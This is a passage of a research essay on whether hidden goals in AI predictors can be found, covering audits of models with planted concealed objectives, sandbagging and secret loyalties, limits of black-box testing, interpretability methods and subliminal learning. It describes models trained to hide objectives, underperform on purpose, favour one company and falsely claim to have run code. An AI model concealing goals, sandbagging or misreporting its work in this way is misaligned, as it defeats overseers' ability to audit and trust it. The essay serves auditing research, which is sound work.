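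Choosing the best of many trained networks is not a dependable remedy either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines whether seeds that do unusually well on one test set also do well on another. The tests measured how often a network's answer provably stays the same under small changes to the image. The correlation between the two test sets was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits but weak for images of frost on Mars.

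Nobody planted a goal in any of these networks, and shortcuts explain their failures well enough. A goal could also vary between training runs while the test score stayed the same. We can't learn from these experiments how often that happens.

### Audits of planted goals

To find out whether auditors can detect an actual goal, researchers plant one and ask other people to look for it. The best-known case is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a language model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it also exploited others that this training had never rewarded. It had apparently learned the general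 objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) also note in *AuditBench*. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included searching the data and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

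The planted objective changed some answers, since the model put chocolate in recipes that didn't need it. Anyone who asked for enough recipes could have noticed this. The teams had to work out that the chocolate and many other small oddities had a common cause. A goal that changed no answers would have left no oddities to start from, so the three teams' success is little evidence about whether anyone could find one.

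One game with human teams is also a small sample, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours and used an AI agent as the auditor. They taught each behaviour to some models with example conversations and to others with 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess.

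In each run, the agent questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all tools, it ranged from 22.2% for the hardest combination of training methods to 51.3% for the easiest.

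One planted behaviour shows why p can be tiny. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through conversation, because it would have had to pose as someone from Anthropic and ask for an opinion on its work. Another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

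Auditors do better when nobody has trained the model to conceal anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. An earlier agent, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

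False alarms can be as much of a problem as misses. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team five models, two of which deliberately performed below their ability on certain tests. The other three had other unusual behaviors but performed normally. After 160 person-hours, the team had caught one underperformer, missed the other and wrongly accused all three normal performers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Five models are too few for a reliable error rate, but in the first phase an accusation was no evidence of underperformance.

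*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a known difference that questioning failed to reveal. Kane and colleagues trained five models that each misbehaved in one way, such as leaving out an obvious danger, but only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the response. Each had a control model that behaved well under the same instructions. They then tried ten prompting techniques meant to bring out hidden behaviour, and collected 100 responses per technique from every model. The misbehaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in the five models and their controls. Some further training on examples of the misbehaviour, however, was enough to separate all five pairs.

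A hundred responses are too few to rule out a small difference. If two models both misbehave 10% of the time, chance alone will often produce a gap of several percentage points between their results, so a real difference of five points could easily be mistaken for noise.

Similar failures also occur when nobody has planted the behaviour. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in language models. They observe that such behaviours have become harder to find as models have improved, and often appear only after widespread use. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. Kane and colleagues' ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this, although the automated search had found prompts that trigger it.

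In the hardest cases, auditors don't know what to ask about. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that a planted loyalty barely changed a model's ordinary answers. Fixed sets of questions never exposed it unless the auditors knew whom it served. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible amount of questioning can find some planted differences.

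It is unclear whether accidental goals would be easier or harder to find than these planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to detect with tools that inspect the network, because narrow training leaves concentrated traces in it. Taylor and colleagues point out that directly trained underperformance may be harder to catch than the accidental kind, because a model that had to reason its way to underperforming might reveal this in its written reasoning. The success rates above are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how likely an audit of a new system is to find a goal.

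### What a clean record supports

A clean test record is much stronger evidence against some goals than against others. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a predictor has a goal that makes it diverge on a fraction p of queries, and a 90% chance that it has no goal and always answers honestly. They run a million random tests and find no wrong answers. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the predictor has the goal.

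| Divergent fraction p | Chance of a clean record if the goal is there | Probability of the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| one in 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0005% |
| one in a million | 0.37 | 3.9% |
| one in a billion | 0.999 | 9.99% |
| zero | 1 | 10% |

The record almost rules out a goal that changes the answer to one query in 100,000, but it is almost no evidence against one that changes the answer to one query in a billion. A system with the rarer goal would give about ten wrong answers in ten billion queries. Ten wrong answers about the weather would probably do no harm, but a single false estimate for the spillway could get past the guardrail and flood the road.

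The engineers are more likely to detect a hidden goal if they ask about situations in which acting on it would help achieve it. Suppose a predictor diverges on one query in a billion overall, but on one in a thousand of the queries about opening the spillway. About 3,000 spillway queries would then be as likely to reveal a divergence as three billion random ones. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. The quirks appeared in about 0.14% of responses on unrelated topics, so a tester who asked only about those topics would need roughly 2,100 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A tester who asked about warships might see the submarine quirk immediately. But testers have to think of asking about warships, and a targeted search that finds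 nothing is evidence only against the goals they had in mind.

If a million random tests turn up no errors, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three answers in a million are wrong. This covers only queries like those they tested and errors they could recognise, and it doesn't rule out wrong answers entirely. If they instead compare two predictors on those tests and find no difference, the same limit applies to the fraction of queries on which the two disagree. The 10% they started from must also come from something other than the tests, perhaps an argument about training like the bound on dangerous Predictors.

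In the last row of the table, p is exactly zero. This row covers the unused goal in Predictor 2 and the used goal in Predictor 3, since both predictors give only honest answers. A clean record is certain with or without the goal, so the probability that the goal is there stays at 10% no matter how many tests the engineers run. To learn whether Predictor 2 ranks futures before it answers, they would have to examine something other than its answers, such as the network itself.

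## What inspecting a network can and cannot establish

Inspecting a predictor's internals can reveal differences that don't appear in any of its answers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies two neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's answer to every query in its family.

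One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing parents for the next generation from 15 candidates. The other had the same architecture but started from random weights and was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the first network's picture of a skull. The two pictures look identical. Each hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so Kumar and colleagues could draw its activity as a picture too. In the bred network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and remains in the later ones, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden layers are a patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the output.

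Kumar and colleagues then varied single weights. In the bred network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorted the whole picture. They call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected places, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

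Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained network when they looked at combinations of units instead of single ones, using another set of axes, and when they moved the weights in random directions. Their evidence is limited to three images in what they call a toy domain. They suspect that large language models have the same flaw, but part of their evidence is that GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly and failed with chickens, ducks and geese. Because the answers there differ in correctness, the example isn't evidence about predictors that give the same answers.

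The skull networks show that inspection can reveal a real difference between networks that give identical answers. To find a goal, though, an engineer also has to work out what that difference is.

### How much can change inside

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ to get its hidden activity, then multiplies that by a matrix W₂ to get its answer. The answer depends only on the product W₂W₁, which many pairs of matrices share. They derived every pair that reaches the lowest possible training error and found that the hidden activity can take almost any form. For example, they chose weights for which a plot of the hidden activity looks like an elephant. They also reshaped the hidden activity of a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits into two elephants, without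 changing its answer on any training image.

Networks can compute the same function with different hidden activity, which is a problem for a general-purpose goal detector. Braun and colleagues fitted a decoder to the hidden activity of one network, then let the weights drift among solutions that compute the same function. The decoder soon stopped working, although the network's answers hadn't changed. A goal detector fitted to one predictor might likewise fail on another that gives identical answers.

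One of their changes is to add hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The neural-network version of Predictor 2 has the same structure. Noise in the weights can expose such units, but noise in the input can't, because the effect of input noise depends only on the function the network computes. Suppose the ranking branch outputs 5, its outgoing weight is 0, and the pump answer is 0.7. If noise moves that weight to 0.1, the answer becomes 0.79, and at −0.1 it becomes 0.59. A network without the branch has no such weight to disturb. In the digit experiments, test error also rose faster with weight noise in networks that had idle units than in the originals.

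An engineer can perturb a network's weights and get evidence that it does surplus computation, but she can't learn from this what the computation is about. A branch that computed digits of π would make the answers just as sensitive to these changes as a branch that represented a goal, if its outputs were as large.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect few unused goals. Braun and colleagues proved that in linear networks, neither the solutions most robust to weight noise nor those with the smallest weights have surplus hidden activity on the training data. Training methods that keep weights small should therefore tend to remove idle branches. But Braun and colleagues describe this as a bias of such methods, not a general law, and their proofs don't cover nonlinear networks.

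### Probes and ablations

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal activity. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether Predictor 1 secretly ranks futures. She trains a probe to pick out which of two futures leaves the reservoir fuller, and it is right 95% of the time. But Predictor 1 may already estimate water levels to answer questions about pressure and floods. The probe could succeed by comparing those estimates itself, even if Predictor 1 never ranks anything.

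Researchers have long known about this problem. *Before the Choice* (2026) reviews the main results, including a 2021 finding by Ravichander and colleagues that probes can be very accurate for properties a model doesn't need for its task. Using a simpler probe helps, but doesn't by itself show that the model uses the property. Hidden activity can also contain information that the network should use but doesn't. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where a model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

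Researchers find out what a network uses by intervening on its components. In an *ablation*, they remove a component's contribution, for example by setting its activity to zero. In *activation patching*, they replace its activity with the activity from another query. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares these methods with probing, using a probe for truthfulness on one of Google's Gemma models. Of the features that mattered most to the probe, only about 12% were also among the features to which the model's answers were most sensitive. Ablating these shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating the same number of random features flipped 1%.

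Probes can also miss activity that affects a network's output. In image networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching certain middle-layer activity changed the count, although probes recovered little information about the count from that activity. In the final layer, probes easily recovered the count from activity at the objects' positions, but patching that activity had no effect.

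Interventions are well suited to detecting goals that a network uses. If the engineer removes Predictor 3's log score, Predictor 3 can't answer properly. That alone is weak evidence of a goal, because removing Predictor 1's estimate for the pump would also ruin that predictor's answer, and an estimate isn't a goal. A better experiment is to replace the log score with the simpler score of q or 1 − q and predict beforehand that the answers will become 1, 0 and 1. If they do, she has good evidence that Predictor 3 maximises whatever score is put there.

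The same experiment cannot reveal an unused goal. Deleting Predictor 2's ranking leaves every answer unchanged, but so would deleting any other idle component, or a useful one that has a backup. Even if the engineer also read the ranking with a probe, she would know only that the network contains an ordered list it doesn't use.

Inspection can, however, prove that a component is unused, which no amount of questioning can do. If every path from the ranking to the answer passes through a weight of exactly zero, the ranking can't change the answer to any query in the family. Weights in trained networks are rarely exactly zero, but the engineer can still calculate a limit on the ranking's effect. Suppose the only path has a weight of 0.0001 and the branch's output always stays between -5 and 5. The branch then changes z, the sum that determines the answer, by at most 0.0005, which moves the pump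 answer of 0.7 by at most about 0.0001. She must first find the branch and trace all its paths, which is far harder in a network with billions of weights.

Interventions can also produce false alarms. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive in normal use but affect its behaviour under an intervention. Suppose a unit passes on only the part of a ranking value that exceeds 10, and no query ever produces a value above 7. If an engineer sets the value to 12, the answer changes, and she may conclude that the network uses the ranking, even though it has never affected the answer to a query. A changed answer is therefore good evidence that the network uses a goal only if the intervention keeps the activity within the range that real queries produce.

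What an inspection finds can depend as much on the method as on the network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case where setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activity with samples from other inputs.

### Many explanations of one network

Even with perfect access to a very small network, standard methods don't single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, so it was small enough for them to search exhaustively.

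Two programs can compute XOR with different intermediate steps and still give the same answers. One can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. The other can check whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual strategies for finding out which steps a network takes. The first looks for *circuits*, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and then interprets their units as logic gates. The researchers found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network. An *interchange intervention* tests the match by giving a variable the value it has for a different input, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking that the outputs still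 agree. The researchers tested two algorithms this way. Both matched perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to locate them in the network.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm strategy. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

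These networks are tiny compared with language models, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over. Recent work suggests it partly does. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components recur reliably across examples of a task, but look much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks, but don't recur reliably within one.

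Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it lets people predict or control the network. They also consider stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation.

The pragmatic reply works for some questions about goals. If every explanation that passes the tests includes a search for the best-scoring answer, it hardly matters that they place the search in different units. But if only some include such a search, the engineer hasn't found out whether the network has a used goal. Stricter criteria would also help with Predictor 2, because an explanation of every part of the network would have to include the ranking.

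### Limits on the mapping

An algorithm's variables rarely correspond to single neurons, so researchers look for them with an *alignment map*, a function that translates hidden activity into the algorithm's variables and back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important are that each layer retains all the information about the input, and that for every possible output, some setting of each layer's activity produces it.

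The proof works because a complex enough map can compute the algorithm itself. It can recover the input from the hidden activity, calculate what the algorithm would do, and set the hidden activity to whatever makes the network produce that output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

If a network version of Predictor 1 meets the result's assumptions, some map will make it look like a score maximiser such as Predictor 3. Other maps will make it look like a program that does as badly as possible at the opposite goal, or one that tries to mislead but has its probabilities backwards. A perfect match between a network and a goal-directed algorithm is therefore little evidence that the network has that goal, unless the researchers restricted which maps they allowed.

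Sutter and colleagues showed that computers can learn such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply the name "Juana". The algorithm they matched to the models has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With complex maps, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, although these models can't do the task. The largest model they tested started to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start of training.

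Allowing only simple maps partly solves this problem. Linear maps, which can rotate the hidden activity but not bend it, matched the largest model well only after the model had learned the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

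Another remedy is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complex map failed. An engineer who thinks she has found a goal in a predictor should likewise test her map on kinds of queries she didn't use to fit it, such as spillway queries if she fitted it to pump queries. A map that passes is much better evidence, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that every false map will fail.

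*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) traces the underlying worry to "triviality" arguments that Hilary Putnam made in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 against theories that put few restrictions on how a computation maps onto a physical system. Philosophers had hoped that adding causal requirements would solve the problem. Sutter and colleagues' result suggests that these requirements are not enough without a limit on the mapping.

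### What competence requires

Some of these difficulties may be avoidable. If good performance requires a certain internal structure, an engineer can infer the structure from the performance without inspecting the network. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves a result of this kind for agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. An agent that does reasonably well on enough multi-step goals must have learned a *world model*, meaning the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another.

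Their proof extracts these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a valve closes properly on 70% of attempts. Before ten attempts, an engineer asks a perfect agent to commit to one of two ways to succeed: at most r proper closures, or more than r. When r is 6, the agent should choose more than 6, which has a probability of 0.65. When r is 7, it should choose at most 7, which has a probability of 0.62. From the switch at 7, the engineer can infer that the agent's choices reflect a probability of about 0.7.

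For an imperfect agent, let P be the true probability, n the greatest number of steps in a goal, and δ the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. The error in the extracted probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7, n = 201 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.05. Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, although the agents failed completely at some goals. The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Aran Nayebi's blog post *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which can control a room's temperature by reacting to it, without predicting anything.

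Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extended the approach to agents that act partly at random, see only part of their environment and do well only on average. He treats predictions as bets. Suppose a river gauge reads the same on two mornings, but it rained heavily upstream before one of them, so the chance of a flood is 0.9 on that morning and 0.1 on the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two mornings has to bet the same way on both, which gives it a 0.9 chance of winning one bet and a 0.1 chance of winning the other. If it remembered the rain, it could have a 0.9 chance of winning each. Good average performance therefore requires a memory that distinguishes such mornings.

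Nayebi also shows that doing well across changing conditions can require internal variables that track those conditions. After a predator disappears from view, for example, an animal may need a lasting estimate of danger to guide where it looks for food and how it gets home. He compares such variables to basic functions of emotion. A predictor may need to track whether the town is in a drought to answer questions about water pressure, but it can do this without preferring rain. An engineer who found that variable could mistake it for a fear or a wish.

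None of this means that a predictor must have a goal. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the goal is an input, and the same world model works for any goal a person supplies. They also stress that they proved only that the agent's choices encode the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their extraction procedure isn't needed for an honest predictor, since anyone can ask it directly how likely an action is to lead to a given result. Predictors that give the same answers all encode the same world model in this sense, whether or not they have a goal.

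Results of this kind work by showing that an agent without the structure must do worse somewhere. Predictor 1 has no goal and does no worse on any query, so no such proof can show that honest answers require one. (With limited time or memory, the comparison could come out differently.)

Honest answers don't rule out a goal either. Nayebi proves that the memories of two near-perfect agents must match, up to relabelling, but only if neither memory contains distinctions that are unnecessary for the tasks. If Predictor 2's ranking adds distinctions between situations that require the same bets, the theorem doesn't apply. If it adds none, the memories of Predictors 1 and 2 match in the theorem's sense, even though only Predictor 2's contains a ranking.

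## Whether later training brings out an inactive goal

Two networks that give the same answer to every query can give different answers after one more training step on the same example, as the original and rescaled pump networks would. So a goal that changes no answer now might change one after the next round of training.

### One step on one example

Network A takes a number x and returns wx, with w = 1. Network B returns wx + c·h(x), with w = 1, c = 0 and h(x) = 3·max(0, x). Because c is zero, both networks return x for every input.

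Engineers now train both networks on one example, with input 1 and target 2. The loss is ½(f − y)², where f is the network's answer and y is the target. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 changes each weight by 0.1 × (y − f) × the sensitivity of the answer to that weight. Both networks initially answer 1, so y − f = 1. The sensitivity to w is 1, and the sensitivity to c is h(1) = 3. After one step, both networks have w = 1.1, and B also has c = 0.3.

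| Input x | Both networks before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

(The calculation holds h fixed. That makes no difference on the first step, because the gradient for any weight inside the branch is multiplied by c, which is still zero.)

The networks still differ after more training on the same example. B already gives the target answer, so it stops changing. A closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step and comes within 0.01 of the target after 44 steps. Both networks then return about 4 at x = 2, but at x = −2 A returns almost −4 and B returns −2.2.

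In general, one small training step on input u changes the answer to input x by roughly the step size times the error at u times the overlap between the two inputs. The overlap is the sum, over all the weights, of the sensitivity at u multiplied by the sensitivity at x. For u = 1 and x = 2, the overlap is 1 × 2 = 2 in A and 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20 in B. The extra 18 comes from the idle branch, even though that branch adds nothing to the answers.

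Nothing in this example makes h a goal. The step made c positive because h(1) was positive and the answer was too low. If the target had been 0, c would have become −0.3. If h(1) had been 0.1, c would have been only 0.01, and the networks' answers would have been 1.101 and 1.1.

The same applies to the neural-network version of Predictor 2, whose ranking of futures is connected to the answer by a weight of zero. Suppose engineers discover a weak wall in the reservoir, so the correct probability of a flood is now higher whenever the water is high. The ranking branch has a high output for futures with a full reservoir, so training on the new data would probably connect it to the flood answers. The ranking would then influence the answers as information about the water level. It would act as a goal only if it shifted answers in a way that tended to keep the reservoir full, and training would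 produce such shifts only if the new data rewarded them, at least by accident.

More data of the same kind doesn't push an honest predictor's answers in a consistent direction. In cases where 70% of the pumps are faulty, the predictor answers 0.7. Under the log score, each faulty pump pushes that answer up in proportion to 0.3, and each sound pump pushes it down in proportion to 0.7. These pushes cancel on average, since 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The predictor's weights may still fluctuate from one example to the next, but a lasting change requires data that moves the posterior or a training objective that rewards something other than honesty.

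### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking that new training data has nothing to do with a worrying goal may not be enough to keep training from bringing that goal out. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that language models picked up a preference from data that never mentioned it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any continuation that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says the cat.

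Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step towards some trait, and the student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs. To a first approximation, the student's step can't move it away from the trait, whatever the inputs.

The core of the argument is short. Let g be the gradient of the loss that measures the trait, and let J hold the sensitivities of the matched outputs to each weight. The teacher's step is −εg, which changes its outputs by −εJg. The student's step towards those outputs is −ηεJᵀJg, where η is its step size. The student's loss on the trait therefore changes by about

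−ηε |Jg|².

A square is never negative, so the loss falls or stays the same. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of this result and extends it to longer training, where it holds only approximately.

Two single-weight networks show why the starting point matters. In network C, a weight s = 1 produces a main answer of 2s and a side output of 3s. The teacher, a copy of C, trains on the main answer until s is 1.2, which also raises its side output from 3 to 3.6. Another copy of C, trained only to match the teacher's side output, must also raise s to 1.2, so its main answer rises from 2 to 2.4. Network D starts with the same two outputs as C, but it computes the side output as 6 − 3s. To reach 3.6, it has to lower s to 0.8, so its main answer falls to 1.6. C and D started with the same outputs and learned from the same data, but their main answers moved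 in opposite directions.

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits using only the digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and sees only images of random noise, on which it learns, without labels, to reproduce the teacher's three spare outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that their student scored more than 50% on real digits, where guessing would score about 10%.

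Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the test 100 times with different random seeds. Accuracy averaged 55.3% and ranged from 26% to 76%. To find out why the effect survives many training steps when the theorem covers only one, they compared the direction that best matched the spare outputs with the direction that best improved digit recognition at each step. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but on 78% of steps they pointed very slightly the same way. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small shared component wherever it was positive, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student still matched the spare outputs equally well. This is good evidence that the overlap caused the learning.

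In a version run by Li and colleagues, students that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2%, while students with different starting weights reached 9.5%, about the same as an untrained network's 8.4%. Students also learned more from noise images than from real digits, so data that looks irrelevant isn't necessarily safer.

In language models, the effect can be large but fragile. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, on number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. The fine-tuned model chose the cat in 91.1% of 2,000 responses, compared with 3.1% before fine-tuning and 2.9% for a control trained on lists from an unbiased teacher. Nief and colleagues found that such results depend on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. With too few or too many added weights, the preference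 was weak or absent, and it disappeared when they trained all the original weights. It also depended on context, with one student model naming wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when there were none. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, a model from Meta.

Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. This seems right for the language models they tested, but not for the digit network. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that the effect also appears in that network with ordinary training of all the weights.

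In these experiments, the students acquired a trait that was already active in the teacher, so they don't show an inactive goal becoming active. They do support the lesson of networks A and B, that nobody can work out what training will do from the data and the current answers alone. They also suggest that if engineers trained a new version of a predictor on an older version's answers, and both came from the same starting weights, the new version might pick up something that those answers don't mention. Bengio and colleagues' ban on training signals from deployed answers would also prevent this if engineers applied it to earlier versions.

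### Suppressed knowledge that comes back

Research on *unlearning* offers a closer parallel to an inactive goal. Unlearning methods train a language model to stop showing certain knowledge, such as facts that could help someone build a weapon. Afterwards the model may answer as if it had never learned those facts. But they may still be in its weights, prevented from affecting its answers, much as foam packing prevents a fragile glass from breaking.

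Retraining can bring suppressed facts back, but it can also teach them to a network that never knew them. To tell these apart, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, suppressed a set of facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. They chose facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated events. For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy on the remaining fifth returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining.

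The result was weaker for invented birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three unlearning methods, recovery stayed below 35%. A control model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In another test, Deeb and Roger made sure the model kept the knowledge by teaching birthdays to the first half of the network's layers and then training only the second half to hide them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays restored it to 83%.

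Deeb and Roger's models still answered differently from models that had never learned the facts. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) came much closer to producing two models that give the same answers. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another, the oracle, only on English. They then trained the bilingual model and a randomly initialized network to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages. The difference between each model's outputs and the oracle's tended towards zero.

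Next they trained all three on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean quickly, while the fresh network learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared when the hidden ability was multiplication and division and the visible one was addition and subtraction. It also held at every learning rate they tried, so it doesn't seem to depend on a particular choice of settings.

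This is the best evidence here that networks with nearly identical answers can respond very differently to the same later training. Very small differences in the outputs might have remained, but they would have to explain why the bilingual model learned much faster than the fresh one when both had learned to copy the same oracle.

### How much less training

The oracle also learned some Korean, so the useful comparison is how much sooner the other model learned it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison for biology, using a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. It tested several ways of removing the model's knowledge of biology, then measured how much biology text each version needed to match the ordinary model's performance on the subject.

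| How the model came to lack the knowledge | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Suppressed after training | 13 million tokens |
| Trained from scratch without biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Trained from scratch without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Stored in a chosen set of weights during training, which the researchers then deleted | 92 million tokens |

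Every version eventually recovered. The suppressed model needed between a sixth and a seventh as much text to do so as the models that had never read about the subject, which is strong evidence that much of its knowledge was still there.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of comparison into a general measure in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They distinguish eliciting an ability a model already has from teaching it a new one, and note that models in the two situations can start with identical performance. Their measure adds up a model's loss on each training example the first time it appears, then subtracts the total loss the finished model would have on the same number of new examples. The result is the amount of predictive information the model absorbed from its training data.

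Suppose two models have to learn a rule for yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both end at 0.1 bits. One has a latent grasp of the rule and needs only two examples before its loss drops, while the other needs fifty. The information each model absorbs from training is its total loss above 0.1 bits. Over 100 questions, that is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 bits for the first model and 50 × 0.9 = 45 bits for the second. Their losses during training therefore distinguish the two models, even though a test before or after training would not.

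Experiments on larger models support the same contrast between suppression and real absence. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove text on dangerous areas of biology. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models given safeguards after training.

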